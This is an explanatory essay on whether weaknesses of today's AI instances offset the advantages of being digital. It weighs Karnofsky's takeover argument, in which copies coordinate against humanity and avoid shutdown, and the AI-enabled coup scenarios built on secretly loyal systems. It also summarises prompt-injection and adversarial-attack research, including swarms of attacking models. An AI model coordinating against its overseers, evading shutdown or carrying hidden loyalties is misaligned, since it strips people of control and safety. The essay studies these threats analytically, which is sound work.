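# Weaknesses of current AI instances and whether they offset the advantages of being digital

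## What digital minds are said to gain, and five weaknesses of today's instances

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. Writers on artificial intelligence have pointed out for decades that such a mind would differ from a biological one in ways that have little to do with intelligence. Its owner can copy it, speed it up, back it up, and share what one copy learns with all the others. Some writers conclude from these digital advantages that a catastrophe below superintelligence is possible, meaning one caused by AI systems no smarter than the best humans rather than by a machine far smarter than any human.

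One reply is that today's AI systems also have weaknesses that humans lack or have to a lesser degree. A paragraph of hostile text can derail them, they lose their work between sessions, and the company that runs them can switch them off. Whether these weaknesses offset the advantages depends on which step of the argument they undermine and how long they last.

### Models, weights and instances

A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that combines them with an input. The developer sets the weights in training, by running the model on enormous amounts of text and many practice tasks and adjusting each number to improve the outputs. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. An instance is one running copy of the model. A data centre can run thousands of instances at once from the same weights,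 and they differ only in the text each is processing.

Suppose a company wants an instance to fix a bug in a program. The operator, the company or person that runs the model on hardware it controls, provides standing instructions (the system prompt), followed by the request. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. Some of the tokens form commands, such as opening a file or running a test. A surrounding program carries these out and adds the results to the sequence. All the information the instance has about the task is therefore in this sequence, which cannot be longer than the context window, the limited amount of text an instance can take into account at once. The model's weights are unchanged when the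 task ends.

Running a model takes much less computation than training it. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion weights for each token, at two arithmetic operations per weight. That comes to 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which a modern chip performs in a small fraction of a second.

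### The digital advantages

Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) is an early survey. He counts as an advantage anything that may lead digital minds to accumulate more "optimization power" than humans, meaning a general ability to achieve goals, including allies and resources. He sorts the advantages into hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and human handicaps such as biased reasoning.

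On hardware, Sotala notes that even a 10% edge in speed gives a mind more than an extra month of thinking every year. Adding processors brings diminishing returns. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of a task can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1−f) + f/n), so a task that is 90% parallel runs a little under ten times faster on a thousand processors. Sotala suggests that surplus processors might go toward something like a larger working memory, with more trains of thought at once. Self-improvement covers a mind editing its own algorithms, or testing changes on thousands of copies and deleting the failures.

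The co-operative advantages matter most for catastrophes caused by AI below superintelligence. A human needs two or three decades before doing productive work, while a copy of a digital mind needs only hardware to run on. Copies might also share one goal, with no free riders among them, and transfer finished skills to each other. Sotala calculates that a mind could spread by malware to 12,000 copies. He starts from the largest estimate he found for a network of hijacked computers (350,000 machines), and assumes that each machine is a hundred times faster than those of his day and that the mind needs 10¹³ operations per second.

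He also defines disadvantages, as factors that leave digital minds with less optimization power than humans, but he surveys only advantages and the conditions they depend on. Copying requires enough hardware, and nearly all the advantages outside the hardware group require minds that are easy to modify. Current models meet the second condition poorly, because developers can retrain the weights but understand little of what most of them do.

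The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up a similar list of ten advantages in 2014, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. In one item, Bostrom imagines a billion copies that synchronise their databases, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. Today's instances have no built-in way to do this.

A recent list comes from Google DeepMind. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, tabulate six advantages that grow as computers improve:

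- speed of input and output (current models take in several books in seconds)
- speed of internal processing
- size of working memory, and capacity to memorise
- independence from any particular computer
- lossless copying, of the program and also of its accumulated memory state
- fast sharing of experience, including the raw learning signal where the instances are alike

On the last item, they caution that a record of what another agent saw and did may not be enough for learning how to act.

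Genewein and colleagues concede few disadvantages of being digital. Analog computation, the kind brains do, could in principle use less energy. Digital systems have to convert signals whenever they deal with the physical world. They also report an argument by N. Lawrence that humans build deep abstractions because they can communicate only slowly, and that machines with fast input and output may never need to build them. Genewein and colleagues answer that training on human data seems to give models human abstractions at least to some degree, but leave open whether that is enough.

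These concessions do not include hostile inputs, forgetting or the off switch. The omission is understandable, since the list covers digital intelligence in general, which need not forget anything. Problems arise when someone assumes that a particular system has the advantages of the whole class.

### From training hardware to a population

The best-known argument that AI could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes post by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He leaves aside whether AI systems would ever turn on humanity and asks only whether they would win if they did. The numbered premises below roughly summarize his argument.

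1. A developer trains an AI system that can do more or less any intellectual task a human could do working remotely from a computer.
2. The hardware that trained the system can then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.
3. Each copy is worth about one capable human.
4. The copies earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to need less of it, so that their number grows into the billions.
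5. The copies coordinate with one another against humanity.
6. The copies secure some servers and property before humans can shut them all down.
7. A coordinated population on the scale of humanity, with human skills and a safe base, could defeat humanity.
8. Therefore, AI systems no smarter than capable humans could defeat humanity.

Karnofsky assumes premise 5, on coordination, for the sake of argument. He sketches several methods for premise 6, such as having human allies rent servers for the copies. He answers the worry that AI systems have no bodies in much the same way.

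The copy estimate in premise 2 divides the computation used to train the system by the computation needed to run it. Computer scientists measure computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the computation used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is a little over 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year each. The division is right, and so is his comparison with a world working-age population of about 5 billion, of which 300 million is 6%. If anything, he undercounts the labour, because a copy that runs day and night works 8,760 hours a year and a full-time employee works roughly 2,000.

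Karnofsky's inputs come from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which uses comparisons with the brain to estimate the computation needed for "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. He describes his figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. That is true of her estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵. According to Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes*, 10¹⁵ is also more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software. But Cotra's central estimate for the AI model itself is 10¹⁶, a hundred times Karnofsky's figure. Using 10¹⁶ with his training budget reduces the number of copies from 300 million to 3 million.

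A model that needs more compute to run also needs more compute to train, though. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to Cotra's report, gives central training estimates of about 10³² FLOP if the model can learn from feedback within seconds or minutes (a "short horizon") and about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP if feedback takes hours or days (a "medium horizon"). With that much training compute, the number of copies recovers, or exceeds any number Karnofsky claimed.

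| Figures used | Training (FLOP) | Running (FLOP per second) | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's own | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | about 320 million |
| Karnofsky's training, Cotra's running cost | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁶ | about 3.2 million |
| Cotra, short horizon | 10³² | 10¹⁶ | about 320 million |
| Cotra, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10¹⁶ | about 95 billion |

The estimated populations are so large because the systems learn slowly. In Cotra's model, the compute needed to train a system is the compute needed to run it for one second multiplied by the seconds of experience it trains on. The training compute is therefore enough to run one copy for each year of that experience, for a year. Karnofsky's system needed 300 million years of experience to reach human level, so it yields 300 million copies for a year. A system that learned as fast as a human growing up, which Cotra counts as 32 years,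 would yield 32 copies.

Karnofsky's number can be roughly checked against real hardware. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the 10¹⁴ FLOP per second that Karnofsky assumes for each copy, that would run only 160,000 copies for a year, but present models need much less. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate therefore divided the tokens OpenAI's hardware produces, about 19 trillion a day, by the tokens that match a human's working day. This gave about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. A report of October 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, works from the memory on AI chips instead. It finds that all the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. This covers the whole world's supply, not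 one developer's, but it suggests that Karnofsky's number is within reach, so the headcount is a weak basis for disputing his conclusion.

### What one copy is worth

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky assumes premise 3, that each copy is worth about one capable human, without stating it as a separate claim. He compares the number of copies with the staff of Intel and Google, the US armed forces and the world's workforce, which makes sense only if a copy and a person are interchangeable units. In a footnote, he allows for fewer but larger copies, or more but smaller ones, provided their total productivity is at least that of several hundred million "human-ish" models. He also writes that each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, engineer or trader.

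He is describing a future system, so he can fairly assume it has whatever skills he likes. Today's systems fall short on skills too. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers applies only to tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which none of six models met the organization's standard for an employee on real tasks from its own office. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index of general capability.

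But skill is only part of what makes a capable human formidable in a conflict. A human conspirator remembers yesterday's plan, keeps the same aims after reading a stranger's cleverly worded note, and can walk out of the building. A system could match human experts on every test of skill and still lack all of these advantages, in which case premise 3 would be false even though premise 1 was true.

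How much that matters depends on the kind of failure. If a weakness only makes each copy less useful, running more copies can compensate. If each copy does a hundredth of a human's work, 300 million copies do the work of 3 million people, which is still a very large organisation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms together multiply effective computing power about tenfold a year. If all of that went into running more copies, two years of growth would make up for the hundredfold shortfall. But doubling the number of copies helps very little if a single message can disable any instance that reads it, or a single operator can stop them all.

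### The five weaknesses

- Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone designs to make a model fail or misbehave. They include jailbreaks, by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and prompt injections, instructions that a third party places in material an AI agent reads.
- Steering by prompts means that the text an instance receives, above all the system prompt, largely settles what it works towards. Two instances with identical weights can end up on opposite sides, one attacking a network and the other defending it.
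- Lack of lasting memory means that an instance holds what it learns during a task only in its context window, since its weights do not change as it works. Later instances start without that knowledge unless it reaches them through external memory, meaning notes or files outside the weights that an instance writes and later instances can read.
- Lack of a body means that an instance acts only through text, code and whatever devices people connect to it. To replace a failed disk or guard a door, it needs a robot or a willing human.
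- Dependence on the operator's hardware means that an instance runs only as long as someone else keeps the chips powered and the program going. The operator can also read the instance's text, cut its access or retrain the model, and no employer has powers like these over an employee.

Sorting the weaknesses into three categories is more useful than calling each one fundamental or temporary, because "temporary" covers both flaws that only a scientific advance would fix and flaws that an administrator could remove today.

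An inherent weakness is one that any agent would have in the same position. For example, a bank clerk who can check only a passport cannot detect a perfect forgery, and neither could anyone else. Such weaknesses count against AI systems only to the extent that they affect AI systems more than they affect humans.

A design-bound weakness is built into the current design of models. Similarly, a film camera cannot show a picture until someone develops the film, however skilled the photographer, and removing that delay took a different kind of camera. How long such a weakness lasts depends on research.

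A circumstantial weakness comes from the way people now deploy models. Similarly, a new employee without a password cannot open the company's files until somebody issues one or the employee steals one. A weakness of this sort can therefore disappear without any progress in research, and even without the operator's consent.

A weakness can belong to more than one of these categories. Forgetting is partly design-bound, because the weights stay fixed while the model works, and partly circumstantial, because an operator may choose to wipe an instance's notes at the end of each session.

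## Three views of what the weaknesses amount to

People who agree that today's instances have these weaknesses disagree about their significance. Some think the weaknesses cancel much of what a mind gains from being software. Others expect them to disappear, or to make little difference while they last. A third group thinks they make a catastrophe more likely. Hardly any of these writers discuss the five weaknesses one by one. Most write about AI takeover in general, so readers have to work out what their arguments imply for a system that forgets its work or follows the instructions in its prompt.

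### The weaknesses cancel much of the advantage

Katja Grace gives the most general argument for this view in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a genius living in the stone age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Almost all the intelligence behind Bob's power is other people's. He inherits the discoveries of everyone who lived between Alice and him, and he can coordinate with millions of living people through banks and the internet. An AI system with the intelligence of one human and nothing else would be in Alice's position.

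Grace thinks an AI system could plausibly pick up most of the inherited knowledge by reading. But reading does not give it a position in society. A person's power depends heavily on whether others employ, pay, listen to or elect them, and people may choose to do none of this for AI systems. When an instance writes an advertisement, for example, its owner collects the fee, and the instance can at most slip in something that serves its own aims. This undermines Karnofsky's premise that the copies earn money and rent more hardware, because by default the money goes to someone else.

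Grace's best example is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. So we should not expect a single system somewhat smarter than a person to outdo a whole weapons programme. But Karnofsky describes 300 million copies, and Grace makes an exception for entities as large as a society. She treats the total amount of AI labour as an open empirical question, and guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing information and at coordinating. Her argument is therefore strong against a lone genius but much weaker against a population of copies, although the copies would still lack pay, rights and position.

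*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post whose author writes as a non-specialist, supposes that human-level AI arrives in 2036 and asks what hundreds of millions of new AI workers would do. If they did research, they would produce designs, which are worth nothing until somebody builds prototypes, finds components, runs trials, gets official approval and wins customers. The post estimates that this takes 10 to 15 years for a drug and several decades for energy technology, though it may take only weeks for a phone app. Yet the first company or country to build human-level AI would probably have it to itself for only six months to two years. A drug that its copies designed in that time would go on sale long after rivals had copies of their own.

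The same author doubts that anyone could manage so many workers. A thousand robots in a mine may be fairly easy to direct. But if the manager of a commodity trading firm suddenly received a thousand new office staff, or a million, they would have to do their tasks in the right order and keep out of each other's way. That takes job descriptions, a hierarchy and a lot of middle management. The author also lists some replies: research may divide into separate pieces, organisations would have years to practise with weaker AI, and more capable AI systems could supervise the rest. These replies seem good enough to show that management problems would delay the use of so many workers but not prevent it. And copies conspiring against humans would not need an organisation that a human manager could follow.

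At 2021 prices, Karnofsky's training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. The 2036 analysis therefore expects governments to pay for human-level AI and to use much of the hardware for drones, mining and surveillance, which leaves less for research. But a government that feared sabotage by rivals would also house its AI in fortified sites with their own power supply. These sites would give Karnofsky's copies the base they need, one that humans cannot easily shut down. The author ultimately thinks that an AI takeover is plausible and that the number of copies is not particularly critical to it. So the analysis gives good reasons to put less weight on the number of copies, but much weaker reasons to reject Karnofsky's conclusion.

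The journalist Timothy B. Lee focuses on the physical world in *Why I'm not worried about AI taking over* (2023), an essay in his newsletter Understanding AI. He argues that a rogue AI would start without manpower, infrastructure or natural resources, and that few if any robots are agile enough to repair a power line or replace a failing server. In the discussion under the essay, he responds to Karnofsky's suggestion that AI systems could develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. Lee supposes that they have a trillion dollars and the labour of a million virtual workers, and lists the obstacles they would still face. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive. The people assembling killer robots will work out what they are making, and some will report it. A factory on a remote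 island would first need a port and an airport, and governments would notice the deliveries. Lee thinks small secret workshops could produce small arms, but not the heavy equipment for a global war.

This argument is convincing about an AI building an army from nothing, but less so about one that takes over existing equipment or causes a catastrophe without an army. One reader points out that a remote worker can already earn money online and hire people in cities the worker never visits. Lee wants humans to keep control of the physical world, which suggests that AI's lack of a body protects people only as long as they choose to keep AI out of robots. Another reader objects that this choice would mean giving up much of what AI and robots could add to the economy.

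In a later discussion on Understanding AI, Lee adds that thinking faster does not make experiments faster. A million AI systems working at a hundred times human speed could design a rocket quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Simulations rest on simplifying assumptions, and only a physical test shows whether those assumptions were right. A reader replies that engineers put up new skyscrapers without first testing prototypes to failure, because they can rely on past data. Both points seem right, since the amount of testing a project needs depends on how far it departs from what people have built before. Lee's point therefore counts most against plans that involve truly new weapons.

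The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), reject the picture behind these scenarios altogether. They regard AI as a tool rather than a separate species, "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are. In slides on the subject, Narayanan distinguishes between the invention of a method, the products people build with it, and the spread of those products through the economy. He also stresses the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably. A model may pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. If he is right, multiplying the number of copies by a score on such a test greatly overstates the work the copies would do.

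Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription that people can and should stay in control. The description could be right even if the prediction is wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that gradual impacts don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies, since the impacts may be gradual only at first. Slow adoption limits how much damage AI systems could do while few institutions depend on them, but it offers less protection once most institutions do.

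### The weaknesses will pass, or will not matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Won’t machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, they deny that machines must have some flaw that offsets their advantages. They imagine that the dodos of Mauritius had a film industry. Dodo screenwriters might have given the human invaders a weakness to make up for their guns and steel, such as an existential angst that paralyses them long enough for the dodos to peck them to death. In reality, the humans' advantages were real. Human brains have drawbacks, but none that make humans the weaker side in a fight with birds. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an army with machine guns usually beats an army without them, and that people love to retell the exceptions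 because they make better stories.

This is a good argument against treating a rival's many advantages as evidence that it has a hidden flaw. Nothing in nature keeps the strengths and weaknesses of two rivals in balance. Having many copies can also make up for a weakness that only makes each copy less productive.

But people have found weaknesses in today's instances, and no one can dismiss these without knowing how large they are. We know that the dodos lost to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that humans would likewise lose to advanced AIs that have vast memories, think ten thousand times as fast as a human, reason more validly, generalise better from fewer lessons and improve themselves. Several of these qualities amount to the absence of a weakness. For example, an AI that learns lasting lessons from a few experiences no longer has the memory problem of today's instances. An AI that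 reasons better than any human also goes beyond one that is only as smart as the best humans. It is fair to assume such qualities in a book about superhuman machines, but applying the comparison to a catastrophe below superintelligence assumes the superiority that is in dispute.

The dodo example also doesn't show where the humans' advantage came from. Guns, steel and ships are the products of a whole society, which fits Grace's account of power at least as well. A commenter under Lee's essay similarly argues that the Europeans who conquered North America were not inherently smarter than the people they met, but had brought modern weapons, and that without any tools they would have needed decades to make guns from scratch. An unarmed sailor would probably have beaten a dodo anyway, so the contest is too lopsided to separate the effects of intelligence and equipment.

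The machine guns make a better test because their drawbacks are well known: they are heavy, they jam, and they use a great deal of ammunition. An army can manage these problems by having soldiers carry the ammunition and clear the jams. It could not use a gun that fired on its own crew whenever an enemy shouted the right word, however fast the gun fired. We have to examine each weakness of today's instances to know whether it is more like the gun's weight or more like its response to the shouted word.

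Another reason to expect the weaknesses to pass is that developers lose business because of them. A company cannot safely give an agent access to its email if a stranger's message can hijack the agent. It has to brief a forgetful agent again every morning, and it cannot use an agent without a body to stack shelves. Anyone who solves these problems can charge for the solution. Grace thinks AI systems have a serious disadvantage as employees because humans cannot be certain how they will behave, but that uncertainty also gives developers a reason to spend money on making them more predictable.

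The economic argument applies to only some of the weaknesses. Customers want systems that follow instructions, and operators want to be able to monitor, restrict and switch off the systems they run. So the market rewards developers for making models resistant to hostile text, adding memory and building robots, but it mostly rewards them for keeping models steerable and under the operator's control. Demand also does not guarantee a solution. Email providers, for example, have had good reason to eliminate spam for decades and still have to filter it.

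Curing one weakness could also reduce an advantage. The 2036 analysis supposes that models will by then keep learning while they work, and considers whether this would make the weights of different copies drift apart in proportion to how long each has been in use. If it did, the copies would remember more but resemble each other less. Near-identical copies are a large part of the reason to expect easy coordination, so a cure for forgetting might weaken that part of Karnofsky's case while strengthening another.

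Some people hold this view about only part of the list. Constantin writes in *Rethinking AI* that she used to doubt whether machine learning was on track to reproduce whatever makes human intelligence special. She now expects the industry to create minds as fully intelligent as humans eventually, but she still thinks that mastery of the physical world has to come from interacting with it. A person can therefore expect forgetting to go away and still think that the lack of a body will hold AI systems back for a long time.

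### The weaknesses add to the danger

Karnofsky describes a catastrophe that begins when AI systems turn against the people who run them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar instead consider systems that do exactly what somebody tells them. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, they argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy.

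Their argument depends on the fact that, in an ordinary coup, a general needs soldiers who will follow him and officials who will keep working the next day. Because many of them may refuse, stall or warn others, this need for cooperation is one of the main protections against tyranny. If AI systems can do the work of the soldiers and officials, the general no longer needs to persuade these people to cooperate.

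Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which this could happen:

- Political or military leaders replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
- The head of an AI project builds in a secret loyalty, so that military robots, for example, pass every security test and then carry out a coup after the army has deployed them.
- A few insiders keep for themselves the use of superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

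The superhuman abilities in the last item are outside the scope of a catastrophe below superintelligence. The other two routes require only systems good enough to replace the people whose cooperation the plotters would otherwise need.

On this view, several weaknesses of today's instances are useful to someone plotting a coup. Because prompts steer instances, a plotter who writes the system prompt can put every instance to work on the coup. Instances also depend on the operator's hardware, which makes a refusal much less troublesome. A colonel who refuses an order can remember it, tell his colleagues and testify about it later, but an operator can delete an instance that refuses, reword the order and try again with a fresh copy. Forgetting helps the plotter too, because a clerk who processes a hundred strange requests may start to see what they have in common, while a hundred instances that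 each handle one request and share no notes can't. If the developer has trained the model to refuse to help with coups, a jailbreak might get around that.

The argument that AI's weaknesses cancel out its advantages does not hold when a person uses AI to stage a coup. Grace and Lee point out that AI systems lack money, legal standing, factories and trusted human allies. A president, a general or the head of a large AI company already has all of these, and mainly lacks enough people willing to help with a coup. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI is a tool that "we" can and should remain in control of, but in this kind of coup the person seizing power controls the tool and uses it to everyone else's harm.

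The obvious objection is that steering can work for both sides. If a drone obeys any sufficiently clever message, the plotters' opponents may find one too, and an attack that works on one copy may work on many. Plotters need systems that only they can steer. Control over the system prompt and the hardware gives them roughly that, but openness to hostile text does not. The view is therefore most persuasive about steering by the operator and much less clear about adversarial inputs in general. The lack of a body also does not support the view, since AI systems cannot replace soldiers on the street without robots.

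A related reply is that obedient AI would at least lower the risk of AI systems seizing power for themselves. If AI systems carried out a coup and handed power to the person who had asked for it, that would be evidence that developers had succeeded in making them do what people want. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the report considers this reply but thinks a human coup would mostly replace futures in which nobody seizes power, rather than futures in which AI systems do. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could not easily use other humans to keep those systems in check, so systems with hidden aims would have an unusually good opportunity to pursue them. This seems right about a coup already under way, but whether obedience reduces the overall danger also depends on how often AI systems would try to seize power without a human plotter.

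The case also relies on Karnofsky's assumption that a copy can take the place of a capable person. If instances are as unreliable as Narayanan suspects, an army of them could fail its commander at a critical moment. But plotters need only enough AI systems to replace the people who would refuse, and they can leave the rest of the work to those who would go along. An unreliable system may be good enough for that before it is good enough to run a country.

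### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement comes down to three questions, which can have different answers for different weaknesses.

1. Does the weakness last? Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of machines that no longer have it, while Lee and Constantin expect at least the difficulties with the physical world to persist. The timing matters as well as the final outcome. A weakness that lasts ten years may give people ten years to prepare, and Grace thinks that a long period with few advanced AI systems would improve humanity's chances of controlling a slow grab for power. That is little comfort if a catastrophe can happen while the weakness is still there.

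2. Can someone work around it while it lasts? An instance that forgets can read notes, and one without hands can pay people who have them. Workarounds have a price, though, and the price is often exposure. Lee's imagined robot factory fails because too many humans have to take part in it, and some of them would talk. So the answer depends on how much help a plan needs from outsiders, and on whether they would recognise what they were helping with.

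3. Does a given catastrophe require overcoming it? Copies that rebel against their operator have to deal with the fact that the operator can switch them off. If the operator is the one staging the coup, they do not, and a weakness that lasts forever and has no workaround would then give the victims no protection at all.

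## Adversarial inputs and whether models can be hardened against them

Of the five weaknesses, vulnerability to adversarial inputs comes closest to letting an enemy turn a model against its own users with the right message. Developers have made it much harder to find hostile messages that work, but nobody has yet shown that a model can resist every such message.

### Instructions and data in one stream

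A payroll program keeps its instructions separate from the records it processes, so nothing in an employee's file should change what the program does. A language model has no such separation, because it computes its output from a single sequence of tokens that includes the operator's system prompt, the user's request and any web page an agent has just opened. Developers label the source of each part and train models to follow the system prompt over a web page. But models learn this ranking only as a tendency, which may fail on inputs unlike those covered in training. Developers also cannot train a model to ignore all instructions in the sequence, because its legitimate aims come from there too.

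An agent also cannot ignore every instruction in the material it reads. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to change a password. One of its tools returns a verification code, which the agent must enter to finish. A model trained to resist prompt injection stopped and asked the user for the code, although the user had told it to complete the whole job alone.

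Sometimes the danger is a false claim rather than an instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay only if this is true, but it can't tell from the wording. The researchers tested two of Meta's prompt injection filters on 8,400 emails, half of which claimed an authority that the user had not granted. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

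### The Go programs

The board game Go is the best place to test whether this weakness disappears as models become more capable, because Go programs have been far better than any human for years.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its response to any position, but had no access to its weights. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

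The attacker was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, and KataGo then failed to detect that the ring was about to be captured. Searching longer helped KataGo only partly, and it still lost 72% of games when it examined ten million positions per move. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out themselves.

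In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences meant to repair the flaw. They had good reasons for optimism, since the programs were superhuman, an attacker could make only legal moves, and a human can explain to a novice how to avoid the trap.

KataGo's developer had already started adding positions from the attack to the program's training. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, which took 8% as much computation as the defence, the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. Another attacker found an unrelated trick that won 91% of games, though it worked less well when KataGo searched for longer.

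Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, beat it in 81% of games. The new attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions, but the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games against a defender that searched far more positions.

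Finally, Tseng and colleagues tried a different kind of neural network, because KataGo's developer had suggested that its network judges groups of stones by local patterns, which fail on very large groups. They built a Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and trained it to roughly the level of top professionals. A retrained attacker won 78% of games against it.

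Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) later combined the two kinds of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, lowering the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 recorded games of the original attacker and did not train a new attacker against the combined network. Both retrained defenders had also done well against attackers they had already faced, so the result doesn't yet show that the combined design is robust.

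The defences did increase the computation needed to attack. In the nine-round contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. But the defenders learned about particular attacks and failed to generalise. Humans see the variations on the ring of stones as much alike and find them about equally easy to deal with. A program can therefore be superhuman on average and still lack a concept that an amateur learns in minutes.

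### From fixed attacks to swarms of attackers

Research on prompt injection has followed a similar course. Early tests, such as the 2024 public benchmark AgentDojo, put the same hostile texts in the emails and web pages that each model read. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 these fixed attacks had stopped working on new frontier models, the most capable of their time.

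That success did not last once attackers could revise their texts. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published adaptive attacks on twelve defences, and Kurakin and colleagues report that the rate of successful attacks rose from nearly 0% to over 90%. The test was demanding, since the attackers, as Ma, Li and colleagues point out in *AutoDojo* (2026), knew exactly which defence they faced, had a lot of computing power and often had human help. But the results showed that good scores against fixed attacks are weak evidence of security.

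People without such resources could also defeat frontier models. In a public competition on the Gray Swan Arena, which Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026, participants consistently found ways past the models' defences. By the autumn, developers had largely caught up. Kurakin and colleagues report that less than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But those attacks had been developed on other models, so the figure may understate how vulnerable these models are to attacks designed for them.

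So Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, replaced the human attackers with AI. They wrote 100 scenarios in which a model uses software tools for a user, and placed the attacker's text in the output of one tool. The attack succeeded if the model then made a specific tool call unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, the attackers had to get a model booking a tutoring session to record someone's blood pressure. The attackers were swarms of 16 instances that shared notes and made up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the model under attack resisted every attempt.

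| Model under attack | Weakest Gemini attacker (3.6 Flash), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

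Gemini 4 Argon resisted all three weaker Gemini attackers in every scenario within 150 attempts. Against attackers running on Argon itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 66% at the full budget. The last three models in the table, all open-weight, hardly resisted at all, although they do well on ordinary capability tests.

The conditions favoured the attackers in some respects. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the defences that Google normally runs outside the model, and the attackers received a graded score that showed how close each attempt had come. The unwanted actions were also harmless individually, so a model's training to refuse harmful requests did little to prevent them. Kurakin and colleagues chose such actions partly because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something malicious. In a smaller test with the outside defences on, a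 weaker attacker still succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

Developers can retrain models on successful attacks, but using more attacks isn't always better. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on an experiment in which one automated tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. After retraining on the larger collection, the model fell for new attacks in up to 19 of 40 difficult cases, compared with 11 of 40 after retraining on the smaller one. The researchers think that the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks, so the model learned little else, which is very close to what happened with KataGo.

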